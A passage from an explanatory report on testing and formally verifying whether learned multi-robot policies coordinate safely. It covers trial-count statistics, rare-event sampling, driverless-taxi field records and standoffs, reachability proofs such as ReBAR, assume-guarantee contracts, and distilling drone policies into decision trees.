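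Training against one kind of attack may not protect a team from others. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes teams that had learned to compensate when an attacker disrupted a single agent, but were still vulnerable when the attacker then disrupted the agents that came to help. Similarly, warehouse robots might cope when one of them stalls but jam when those steering around it also meet an obstacle.

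An attacker may be able to disrupt coordination by altering what robots observe, without controlling any of them. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, altered agents' observations so that they perceived their surroundings inconsistently and could not collaborate. Their attacks worked across 22 simulated environments without access to the policies' weights. A first-come, first-served convention at the crossing would have the same weakness. If A arrives 0.3 seconds before B, but an error makes B's sensors place A half a second further back, each robot will act as if it had arrived first.

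### How many clean runs are enough

If a search fails to find a problem, the tester still has no estimate of how often problems occur. That requires trials drawn at random from the encounters the robots will actually have. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If the tester wants that chance to be no more than 5%, then

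(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − p) is negative. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, n is 2,995, and for 1 in a million it is about 3 million. If two robots met once a minute without a break, 3 million encounters would take 5.7 years.

After 2,995 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, a run this long without a failure would happen at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that the robots have a 95% chance of being safe. If exactly one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,740 trials in total to support the same claim. If engineers repair the policy after a failure, the count has to start again because the policy is new.

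For a small number of trials, the upper bound on p is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>. If two drones race three times without colliding, the bound is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 63%, so the result is compatible with a collision in more than half of all races. For the four races in which no other drone touched Marvin Schaepper's, the bound is 53%.

Three races with two pilots produce six pilot records but only three trials for collisions, because a collision between the two drones, or its absence, appears in both pilots' records. Using n = 6 would wrongly lower the bound to 39%. Even the three trials may not be independent if the pilots learn from one race to the next or if all three races share the same course and weather.

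Simulation makes it easy to overcount trials. If the policies are deterministic and the simulator has no randomness, running one starting state 3,000 times amounts to a single trial. What counts as a trial also depends on the claim. Three thousand varied encounters between two robots from one training run can support a claim about that pair, but they are only one trial of the training method, which might produce a bad convention next time. If 20 training runs all produced good conventions, the method could still fail in up to 14% of runs, at 95% confidence.

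Results from guided searches do not belong in the formula. The 22.7% failure rate that Gross and colleagues found with genetic search and DisQ applies to the starting states they selected, while the rate in ordinary use was 5% by definition. A guided search that finds no failures does not necessarily give a cautious estimate either, because it may have picked easy cases. DisQ picked unusually easy ones for the three agents with a shared network.

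### Rare events, simulators and partners

Engineers can estimate rare failures without millions of runs if they know how much their selection has distorted the sample. In a method called importance sampling, they run dangerous encounters more often than they occur and give each one less weight. If encounter x has probability f(x) in use and g(x) in the test, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) Σ f(x<sub>i</sub>)/g(x<sub>i</sub>), summed over the runs that failed.

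Suppose robots arrive at the crossing almost simultaneously in 1 encounter in 1,000. The tester makes half of 10,000 runs near-simultaneous and finds 50 failures, all in that half. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/10,000, or 1 in 100,000. Random sampling would probably have found no failures in 10,000 runs.

That estimate depends on ordinary encounters being safe. The 5,000 ordinary encounters tested produced no failures, but that only puts an upper bound on their failure rate of about 6 in 10,000, which is 60 times the estimated total. Importance sampling therefore works well for measuring a failure that a search has already found, but does little to rule out others, which could be more common.

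Another method, called splitting, divides a rare failure into less rare stages. Suppose robots come within a metre of each other in 1 encounter in 100, within 20 centimetres in 1 in 100 of those, and touch in 1 in 100 of those. The collision rate is then 1 in a million encounters. The tester can estimate the probability of each stage with a few thousand runs, by restarting the simulation from states saved from the previous one. This works less well for deadlocks, because it is harder to identify the stages that lead to one.

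All these figures describe the simulator. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, three million clean runs would tightly bound the failure rate in simulation but not on the real floor. Physical trials are the only direct check, and 300 clean ones would bound the real failure rate at only about 1%. Testers can learn more from these trials by comparing stopping distances and the order of arrival with the simulator's predictions, since differences can reveal errors in the simulator long before anything crashes.

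Simulated traffic also has to respond to the robot under test. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the driverless-taxi company does not rely on replaying recorded traffic because the recorded cars carry on regardless of what the tested car does. In a coordination test, if A's movement is a recording, A will not slow when B goes first, so the test can show how B reacts to A but not whether the two have a working convention. Waymo instead simulates road users that react, and reports driving tens of billions of miles a week in simulation. The results then depend on how realistically the simulated road users react.

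The failure rate depends on which partners the robots meet. Suppose 1% of a fleet's encounters involve a robot with an old version of the software. A random sample of 2,995 encounters will include about 30 of these. If no failures occur in the sample, the overall failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, but the upper bound for encounters with the old version is 9.5%. An operator who later brings more robots with the old version back from repair can no longer rely on the overall figure. Testers need to count encounters and failures separately for each kind of partner so that they can recalculate the overall bound whenever the mix changes.

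### What driverless fleets show

Driverless taxis have by far the largest field record of robots sharing space with others. Their coordination is only partly learned, because they also follow traffic law, carry detailed maps and can ask remote staff for guidance. Waymo also has a separate system that checks each planned path. But the law leaves many situations unsettled, such as which of two cars should reverse in a narrow street, and driverless taxis increasingly meet each other.

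By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 182 crashes, which puts the rate between roughly 0.58 and 0.77 if crashes are independent. Waymo counts 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where giving way matters most, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of roughly 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

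This is strong evidence that the cars rarely injure anyone, but much weaker evidence about how driverless cars interact with each other. Waymo sorts crashes by type, such as intersection or head-on, and does not publish a separate crash rate for encounters between two of its own cars. Most of those miles were driven among humans, who may do much of the adjusting needed to avoid crashes. The low crash rate may not hold with a new partner that behaves differently.

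A car can also keep its crash rate low by stopping too readily. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick of Waymo acknowledges that overly passive cars become disruptive. In June 2026 a woman filmed two Waymos that sat through ten green lights before she called the emergency services. Wilson, in *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*, reports that they had not moved after 50 minutes. Nobody crashed, so the incident would not count against the injury rate. In the terms used for the warehouse crossing, the cars satisfied the safety property but not the liveness property.

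Standoffs between driverless cars are harder to count, because most reports come from bystanders. On 6 December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. Waymo said that two of them had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn (KTVU, *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*). The third, coming the other way, appeared to have stopped when it sensed them (ABC30, *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco*, 2025). The cars were empty, so the injury figures would omit this collision too.

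California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* describes an earlier jam, in November 2024, with two Waymos stuck behind a delivery van and two more facing them. It quotes an expert who says each vehicle "acts independently to stay safe", which can cause confusion at close quarters. DM News' *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street* describes a video of something closer to the game of Chicken. Two Waymos met in a street wide enough for one, and both repeatedly edged forward and hesitated. Two copies of one policy might behave that way if neither had a usable reason to go first, but so might two cars waiting for remote guidance, and the video doesn't show which was the case.

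Driverless cars from different companies have also started to meet on the road. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, relays a passenger's account of a Waymo that turned into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with a driverless Tesla, while another Waymo came up behind it. The encounter was a natural but uncontrolled cross-play trial. The Tesla had no room to reverse, so even a perfect convention about which car backs up might not have cleared the street.

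Cars that run the same software can also fail together, so their results are not independent. In November 2026, *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) described 23 Waymos queuing behind one vehicle on a San Francisco street, apparently because a double solid line kept them from passing it. Counting these as 23 failures would exaggerate how often the problem arises, and 23 cars that all passed a parked truck safely would be much less evidence than 23 independent trials. Ludwick had used a stopped delivery truck as an example of conflicting rules, since drivers should neither cross the line nor obstruct traffic.

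A power cut had a similar effect on a larger scale. Waymo's cars request remote guidance when they find a traffic light out of order. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) reports that when part of a city lost power, these requests quickly overwhelmed the staff. Waymo lawyer Allison Drutchas said the safeguard had become counterproductive and that cars should sometimes treat such junctions as four-way stops without waiting for an answer. Millions of separate encounters with single broken lights would not have revealed this failure, because it depended on many cars requesting help at once.

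Crash reports and videos would not be enough for an examiner to learn what convention the cars follow. For each meeting between driverless cars, the operator would have to record both software versions, what each car observed, what it did and whether a person intervened. The examiner could then rerun the encounter with one car delayed or removed, as at the warehouse crossing. The operator would also have to log the meetings that went smoothly. Otherwise the examiner could not tell whether two cars get stuck once in ten meetings on narrow streets or once in 100,000.

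## Proving that learned policies will not collide

Testers can simulate millions of crossings and still miss a starting position that leads to a collision, while a proof covers every starting position in its model. Researchers can now fairly routinely prove properties of a single decision by a small neural network. For two networks that react to each other, they have done so only under assumptions that few working robots would meet.

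### One decision at a time

Suppose a checker wants to prove that B's network never outputs "go" while A is in the square. The checker describes a set X of inputs, such as every position of A inside the square with a sensor error of up to 5 centimetres, and a set Y of unsafe outputs. If f is the network, the checker must show that no input x in X gives an output f(x) in Y.

X contains infinitely many inputs, so nobody can test them all. Most tools rely on the structure of a common type of network, built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once a solver fixes which units pass their number on, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But 40 units can have up to 2<sup>40</sup> of these patterns, about a trillion. Solvers can rule out many at once, but the problem is NP-hard, and every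 known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* describes two main approaches. Exact solvers either find an input that breaks the property or prove that none exists. Bounding methods calculate a range that contains every possible output. If the range lies wholly outside Y, the property holds. If it overlaps Y, the network may be unsafe or the range may be too wide, so the tool splits X into smaller pieces and tries again. Approximation can save a lot of time. For a network that gives aircraft vertical avoidance advice, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the unsafe inputs, while an approximate one mapped 90.8% of them in 12.8 seconds.

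Checking each of a policy's decisions perfectly may not prove that it avoids collisions, because a series of turns that each look acceptable can still end in one. Research on ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, showed this. ACAS Xu looks up its advice in very large tables, and researchers trained neural networks to replace the tables and save memory. Those networks became a standard exercise for verification tools, nearly always one output at a time. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the networks in a closed loop with the aircraft's motion in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed advice instantly and an intruder that flew straight, and still found encounters that ended in a collision. The result applies to an early research prototype and not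 to ACAS Xu itself.

To check what happens over time, a tool has to feed each network's output into a model of the robots' motion, feed the new positions back into both networks, and repeat. With two networks of 40 ReLUs each, ten steps involve 800 units, compared with 40 for one network at one step. Bounds also widen, because any slack in one step adds uncertainty to the next. According to the survey, only three of the tools it compares can analyze more than one step, and this kind of verification has no standard benchmarks.

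### Working forwards and backwards

Reachability analysis handles the closed loop by calculating with whole sets of states. A forward analysis starts from all the robots' possible starting positions and works out everywhere they could be after one step, two steps and so on. If none of these sets contains a collision, the robots will not collide during those steps. A backward analysis starts from the collisions and works out which states lead to them. Most researchers work forwards. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) attributes this to backward methods scaling poorly, since calculating backwards through a neural network is particularly hard.

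Forward analysis, however, can fail to prove that robots won't collide even when they avoid each other well. Suppose a robot drives towards a parked one and steers round it, on the left from some starting positions and on the right from others. After a few steps, its possible positions form a horseshoe around the parked robot. Many methods enclose these positions in a single convex shape, meaning one without dents or holes, to keep the calculation manageable. Any convex shape that contains both arms of the horseshoe also contains the space between them, where the parked robot stands, so the analysis reports a possible collision even though none can happen.

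In *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024) analysed a moving agent and a stationary one. None of their simulated runs ended in a collision, but forward analysis could not prove the pair safe. Backward analysis could, because the collision states form one compact region and no state outside that region led into it.

### How ReBAR works

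Dong and colleagues presented ReBAR (Relative Backward Reachability) as the first algorithm for formally verifying collision avoidance between several agents controlled by neural networks. It has four steps.

The first is a change of coordinates. On a map of the floor, a collision could happen anywhere, so the states that lead to one would cover the whole map. ReBAR uses the position of robot j relative to robot i,

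p = (x<sub>j</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>j</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>).

All collisions then fall in one small region around the origin, called the collision set C. For robots with a radius of 0.5, the researchers set C to be the square in which both coordinates of p lie between −1 and 1.

The backprojection set P contains every relative position from which the actions chosen by the two policies lead into C at the next step. If P accounted for every possible action instead, it would include all positions where the robots are close enough to ram each other, and no pair of policies would ever pass.

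P can have an awkward shape, so ReBAR encloses it in a polygon, P̄. To place each side of the polygon, it picks a direction **a** and solves this problem:

minimise **a** · p<sub>t</sub>, subject to s<sub>t</sub> ∈ S, s<sub>t+1</sub> = F(s<sub>t</sub>) and p<sub>t+1</sub> ∈ C.

Here s<sub>t</sub> is the robots' joint state at time t, S is the region that the proof covers, and F applies both networks and the laws of motion. The problem is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU that could either pass its input on or output zero has a variable that is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The solution gives how far P extends in one direction, and the side is placed at that distance.

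The proof ends by checking whether P̄ lies inside C. If it does, this calculation about a single step guarantees that robots that start apart never collide. Suppose the robots are apart now, so p is outside C. Then p is also outside P̄, and therefore outside P, which means that the next step does not lead into C. The robots are still apart after that step, so the same argument applies to every later one.

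The argument holds only if the robots stay inside S, since the calculation covers nothing outside it. The calculation also checks positions only at each time step, so two fast robots could clip each other's corners between steps undetected. To account for this, an engineer would have to use short steps or enlarge C.

### Two robots in a corridor

The lemma is easy to apply by hand to two robots driving towards each other in a corridor. Let d be the distance between them in metres, where any value below 1 counts as a collision. The distance shrinks by 0.5 metres per step until d falls below some threshold, and then the robots stop.

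| Robots stop when d is below | States that lead to d < 1 at the next step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | d < 1 | Verified, because only collisions lead to collisions |
| 1.2 | d < 1 and 1.2 ≤ d < 1.5 | Not verified, because robots at 1.3 move to 0.8 |

With a threshold of 2, robots move closer only when they are at least 2 metres apart, so each step leaves them at least 1.5 metres apart. Even if their sensors overestimate the distance by up to 0.5 metres, and they move closer from as little as 1.5 metres, they still stop at least 1 metre apart.

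With a threshold of 1.2, testing could easily miss the fault. Robots that start 5 metres apart close to 1.5 metres, then to 1.0, and stop safely. The same happens from any whole number of metres, so a tester who tried only those distances would never see a collision. Robots that start 5.3 metres apart reach 1.3 and then 0.8, which counts as a collision. Across a range such as 5 to 10 metres, 60% of starting distances lead to a collision.

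The example also shows how an approximation can be too cautious. ReBAR would enclose the two unsafe ranges in a single interval, from 0 to 1.5, which includes distances from 1.0 to 1.2, where the robots are standing still and safe.

The robots do not reach their destinations in either version. The verified pair stops permanently between 1.5 and 2 metres apart, which satisfies the lemma but not the liveness property.

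### What ReBAR has and has not proved

Dong and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots whose networks had learned from a million examples to copy a hand-designed avoidance method. The calculation took 11.2 seconds on average on a desktop computer. It did not prove the pair safe, because P̄ extended beyond the collision set even though the networks closely copied the hand-designed method. This happened particularly when robot 2 was to the lower right of robot 1. Their paths tended to cross from there because robot 2's goal was to the upper left of robot 1's goal. Two million random simulations had missed some of the cases that the calculation flagged, but the calculation is approximate and may also flag safe states.

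A polygon that fails the lemma can still help while the robots are running. Each robot knows both robots' positions to within some error. A much simpler calculation that doesn't involve the networks checks whether any relative position within that error lies in P̄. If none does, the robots cannot collide at the next step. The check took 1.4 milliseconds on average. One step may be too little warning for a heavy robot to stop, and the researchers also calculated polygons for up to five steps.

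In systems of two to ten robots, the main calculation took between 200 and 320 seconds per pair. Ten robots form 45 pairs, so a single computer processing them one at a time would need about four hours. These figures cover only computing time. The robots had not been trained to avoid one another and, as expected, the method found unsafe regions.

Checking robots in pairs is sounder for collision proofs than for partner tests, where agents that coordinate in pairs can fail in groups of three. In ReBAR, each network receives the positions of the whole team, and the calculation for one pair allows the other eight robots to be anywhere in the region. If all 45 pairs passed, no two robots could collide, whatever the others did. However, the calculation also covers arrangements of the team that may never occur, and a single bad one is enough to make a pair fail.

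The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The robots' motion must follow a known linear formula, so the guarantee doesn't cover robots whose wheels slip more on some parts of the floor. The networks must be feedforward, with no memory, and consist of piecewise-linear units such as ReLUs. In the ten-robot test, each network had two layers of 20 units. Every robot must also know the state of the whole team within a fixed error, but many learned policies use only local observations.

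The checker also requires both robots' weights, and changing either network voids the result. Rechecking is manageable if the networks are as small as these. The earlier example of a fleet with ten software versions had 55 pairings, which ReBAR could recheck in about ten minutes at 11 seconds each, or about five hours at 320 seconds each.

Later methods relax some of these assumptions. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, extend backward analysis to nonlinear motion and combine it with forward analysis. They calculate an outer set, which contains every state that leads to the target, and an inner set, which contains only such states. If the target is a collision, the outer set can prove safety, and the inner set, unlike ReBAR's polygon alone, can confirm that a failure is real. They report that their algorithms significantly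 outperform earlier ones. Approximation remains hard to avoid. According to *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025), the exact closed-loop problem can be written as one large optimisation, but limited computing power often leads researchers to use methods that are sound but incomplete, meaning that whatever they prove is true but they may fail to prove that a safe system is safe.

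### Policies with memory

A robot with a limited view often needs to remember what it saw a moment ago. Recurrent networks do this with a hidden state, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step. B's action at the crossing then depends on both its present observation and its hidden state, so the checker has to consider every hidden state B could be in.

Checkers usually simplify the problem by giving each number in the hidden state its own range. Suppose one number is high if A was approaching a second ago, and another is high if the corridor was empty at that moment. No real history makes both high, but letting each vary from 0 to 1 includes that combination. If the network would do something dangerous in that impossible state, the checker reports a false alarm.

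Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that it is #P-hard to calculate exactly what share of a policy's possible hidden (memory) states leads to unwanted actions. #P-hard counting problems are at least as hard as NP-hard ones, so they estimate the share instead. They run the policy, collect the hidden states that occur, and train a classifier to recognise states that could occur. They then sample from those states and report what share leads to an unwanted action, with a stated margin of error and confidence level.

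This is a much weaker result than ReBAR's. It measures a share of the space of hidden states, which may differ greatly from how often the robot is in those states. If 2% of the possible states make B go when it should wait, B could be in one of them every day or hardly ever. The classifier also learns which states are possible by training on histories that the trained policies produced, so a new partner that moves differently could put B into a hidden state that the classifier would have rejected as impossible.

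*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) presents a strict proof method for systems of several agents with memory, acting over time in an uncertain environment. It can check temporal properties like those written out for the crossing. According to the paper, earlier methods lacked at least two of these features. However, the method requires everything in the system to be expressible in piecewise-linear formulas.

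### When every robot passes and the team fails

For teams, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* proposes a definition that avoids much of the extra work. A cooperative team is in violation if at least one agent i has a possible hidden state h<sub>i</sub> in which its network, given its observation o<sub>i</sub>, produces an unsafe output:

violation ⇔ there is an i and a possible h<sub>i</sub> such that f<sub>i</sub>(h<sub>i</sub>, o<sub>i</sub>) ∈ Y.

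A checker can then examine the agents separately and in parallel, and the worst agent determines the result. Marzari and Marchesini use the same definition and point out that it keeps the problem tractable.

The result at the crossing depends on what goes into Y. Suppose A and B have both stopped at the edge of the empty square, and the checker gives both robots the same rule.

| Rule for each robot | What two robots that keep the rule can do |
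|---|---|
| It may enter whenever the square is empty | Both enter and collide, and neither has broken the rule |
| It may never enter | Neither crosses |
| It may enter unless another robot is waiting | Both wait forever |
| It may enter unless a robot is waiting on its right | A enters and B waits |

Under the first rule, "go" is a safe output for each robot, so both robots pass the check and still collide. Under the second, the check rules out collisions, but only by preventing the robots from doing useful work. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates the problem with two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where only (1, 1) is unsafe. If each agent may do only what is safe whatever the other does, both must always choose 0, even if the team would earn the most reward from (1, 0).

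Checking agents one by one can work, as the fourth rule does for two robots, because that rule includes a convention about who gives way. Somebody has to supply that convention and show that robots that follow it separately are safe together. The survey's definition does neither, and the survey lists the question of when separate checks are enough as an open problem.

### Contracts between robots

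*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) explains the basic rule of assume-guarantee reasoning for a system with two parts. To prove that the whole system has a property G, the checker picks an assumption H, proves that the first part ensures G whenever H holds, and proves separately that the second part always makes H true.

At the crossing, G means that the robots are never in the square together. H could be that B stays out while A is waiting or inside. The checker then has two smaller proofs to complete, each involving only one network. The first must show that, given H, A enters only when the square is empty. The second must show that B's network never chooses "go" while A is waiting or inside, however A moves. If A breaks down, the operator can replace it with any robot that passes A's half of the contract, without checking B again, whereas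 ReBAR requires a new calculation for every new partner.

Often each robot has to rely on the other, and then the reasoning can become circular. If A must behave only as long as B does, and B only as long as A does, both can misbehave at the same moment without either breaking the contract. An earlier solution was to put the robots in order, so that each relies only on those before it. Adalat and colleagues instead certify all the obligations together:

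1. They give each robot an obligation and check that the obligations together imply the safety property.
2. They list all the states of the model in which no robot has broken its obligation.
3. They try to give each robot a list of permitted actions such that every combination of permitted actions leads to another state on the list. If this is impossible in some state, they delete that state.
4. They repeat the third step until there is nothing left to delete, and check that the starting state has survived.

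When both robots are at the edge of the square, A's list would contain "wait" and "go", and B's would contain only "wait". Both combinations are safe, so neither robot needs to know what the other is about to choose. Adalat and colleagues prove that robots choosing only from such lists always satisfy the safety property.

In one of their six simulated tasks, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. A checker that assumes the holders may leave at any time must keep the runner out of the doorways. Once each holder is obliged to stay on its plate, the checker can let the runner through.

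In their system, a separate component blocks any action that is not on the lists, so the guarantee does not show that the networks have learned to keep the contract. Proving that already trained robots keep it would require a checker to find obligations that their networks never break. If B's network gives way in all but a few odd states, H is false and the proof fails, although the checker identifies the states where the network needs repair.

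The method also requires a model with finitely many states, and each robot must be able to work out its own list from what it can observe. If B cannot see whether A is waiting behind a shelf, B cannot tell whether it may go. The contracts cover only safety, so they do not guarantee that the robots make progress.

In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary (2026) write contracts that also require progress, each with a time limit and a minimum probability of success. In one test, agents that move like a knight, a king and a rook press plates to open gates so the king can reach a throne. Across three benchmarks, with five training runs each, the trained teams succeeded in every final evaluation. This success was measured empirically, and the team's guarantee depends on estimates of how often each agent succeeds.

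Their framework also avoids the problem of the crossing, because it assumes that an agent can idle without interfering with the others, and in the chess task several agents may stand in the same cell. In a warehouse, though, an idle robot blocks the aisle. The agents also need messages to tell one another when they have completed a step. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) conclude that nobody has yet applied assume-guarantee contracts to learned policies at the scale that practical robots need.

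### Proofs for any number of robots

A warehouse may have 20 robots today and 30 next month, and the number of states to check grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each robot can be in 100 states, two robots have 10,000 joint states and ten have 10<sup>20</sup>. For some systems, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, calculate a cutoff, which is a team size where the result of checking one team applies to teams of any size.

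Checking a few small teams would not be enough. The yield-to-the-right rule first fails with four robots at the crossing, so a valid cutoff for it would have to be at least four. Kouvaros and Lomuscio note that the general problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve it for every system. Their result therefore covers a restricted class of models. A checker would have to show that the robots belong to that class before relying on a cutoff, which is difficult if neural networks control them.

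Another approach is to prove a property of a small group of robots and reuse the result. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, train two functions alongside each robot's policy. One measures the robot's distance from its goal, and its value must keep shrinking. The other is a barrier function, like the one used earlier to measure shared responsibility, and its value must never become negative. How fast each function may change depends on the neighbours' values, so the proof can account for their cooperation. A verification tool searches for states that break these conditions, and the researchers add those states to the training data and repeat the process until the tool finds none.

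Training and verification took about 2,223 seconds for three simulated vehicles following a leader. Starting from scratch with six vehicles took 7,207 seconds, and with 30 the process did not finish within the time limit. The researchers therefore reused the result for three vehicles in platoons of 30 and 300, which took no extra computing time. They justify this with a theorem that certificates carry over between systems whose vehicles have the same dynamics and the same arrangement of neighbours.

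The theorem as stated does not appear to cover that step. It requires each vehicle in the new system to correspond to a different vehicle in the verified one, which is impossible when the new system has 30 vehicles and the verified one has three. The gap may be repairable, because vehicles far down a platoon face much the same situation as those near the front. But one of the conditions for reaching the goal depends on how all the vehicles influence one another, so somebody would have to check it for the longer platoon.

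A platoon also fixes in advance which vehicle goes first. Its vehicles stay in line, and each receives the others' positions and speeds by radio. The researchers leave delays and real hardware to future work.

In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) took a reachability method outdoors with eight drones and found that radio delays were important. Every half second, each drone calculated a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast it to the others. If a drone received a box that overlapped its own, it braked and hovered. In flight tests, the researchers ordered all eight drones to the same point, and none collided.

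The slowest message in the first round of flights took just under a second. In the second round, one took 2.8 seconds, which left 1.2 seconds of a four-second forecast. The drones' processors could in theory have handled a swarm of 3,968, but the radio network would have failed long before that. This check runs during flight and proves nothing about a learned policy, but it shows that a theoretically sound guarantee can depend on an ordinary component such as a radio network. Few researchers find out whether theirs does, as only 8% of the 330 papers on robot swarms that Phillips and colleagues surveyed included any outdoor experiment.

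### Large models

The networks in these proofs are far smaller than those in the most capable robots. Figure's first Helix, for example, combined a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters and a movement policy with 80 million. It is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movement.

A network's architecture, as well as its size, can make it hard to verify. Manganaris and colleagues report that many verification tools handle only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks with piecewise-linear units, while the best robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models. A transformer weighs the parts of its input against one another with a formula that is not piecewise linear, so ReBAR's method of switching units on and off doesn't apply. A diffusion model builds up an action from random noise over several rounds,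 and the tool would have to include every round in its analysis. Researchers have begun to adapt reachability analysis to such networks, but Manganaris and colleagues expect that the complex networks in real robots will require further or entirely new techniques. They found that forward and backward methods had succeeded mostly on small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

Camera input makes proofs harder in a way that better solvers would not fix. When positions are given as coordinates, a few inequalities can express "robot A is in the square". No comparable formula describes every image in which A is in the square, across all lighting conditions and with A partly hidden by a shelf. A proof about a vision-language-action model would need such a formula, or a trustworthy model of the camera and everything in front of it. An alternative is to prove properties of a simpler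 model that copies the network's behavior. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) does this with decision trees.

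## Translating and inspecting the network

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. At the crossing, a tree for robot B might test whether another robot is within 3 metres and whether it is on B's right, and choose "wait" if both are true. People can read a small tree, and checking tools handle trees far more easily than neural networks. Engineers can therefore train a tree to copy a network's choices, a process called *distillation*, and check the tree. They must then either show that the result also holds for the network or let the tree control the robot.

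### Copying drone policies into trees

Farooq and Iqbal distilled the policies of simulated drones that work in teams to capture three stationary targets on a 20-by-20 grid. At each step a drone moves one cell or stays where it is. It can detect a target only within 2 cells, but it sends one of 128 message codes to every drone within 8 cells. The drones learned how to use the codes through training, without a written protocol.

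A drone's observation is 14 numbers. Trees trained on these alone copied the network poorly, partly because each question in a tree concerns a single number, while the distance between two drones depends on four coordinates. Farooq and Iqbal therefore calculated 50 features for the trees to use.

| Information available to the tree | Choices that match the network's |
|---|---|
| Raw observations | 78.2% |
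| Distances, directions and other spatial features added | 89.4% |
| Features of the received messages added | 94.7% |
| Features of the task added, such as captured targets and time left | 97.9% |

The final trees have about 1,800 questions each, too many to read through, but no single decision takes more than 15. For an audit, the researchers suggest extracting the 8 to 15 questions that lead to collision-prone decisions.

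The trees were much less accurate when drones exchanged lists of continuous numbers instead of codes. They matched only about 85% of those drones' choices, even though the drones did the task almost as well. A designer who expects an audit therefore has a good reason to limit robots to a fixed set of codes. The study doesn't show how well trees would copy robots that exchange no messages and rely on one another's movements.

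### From trees to a collision probability

Farooq and Iqbal then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. According to *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), such a tool calculates a probability over the whole model, with only a small numerical error, whereas a simulator estimates it from sample runs.

A model of five drones has too many joint states to check at once, so the researchers checked the drones in pairs and added up the results:

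P(any collision) ≤ Σ<sub>i<j</sub> P(drones i and j collide).

If the figure for each pair is right, the sum cannot be too low, but it may be too high because it counts a run twice if two pairs collide. For three drones, the sum was 0.12%, while a direct check of the whole team gave 0.10%. The sum grows quickly with team size. Ten drones form 45 pairs, so at 0.03% per pair the sum would be 1.35%, above the researchers' limit of 1%, even though each pair is as safe as before.

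The five-drone team met 16 of 18 properties. The table gives the five safety properties and the two failures.

| Property, over a run of up to 200 steps | Result | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | 0.3% | At most 1% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | At most 5% |
| All drones keep a minimum separation | 97.2% | At least 95% |
| The team deadlocks | 0.8% | At most 2% |
| All drones stay linked by radio | 94.3% | At least 90% |
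| The team captures all three targets | 43.8% | At least 50% (failed) |
| The drones take on different roles | 68.8% | At least 75% (failed) |

The requirements are lenient. At a collision rate of 0.3%, an operator who flew 330 missions a day could expect about one collision daily. The definition of a collision is also narrow. It counts only two drones in the same cell, so it misses drones in neighbouring cells that fly straight at each other and swap places. The separation property, which fails in 2.8% of runs, would catch this case.

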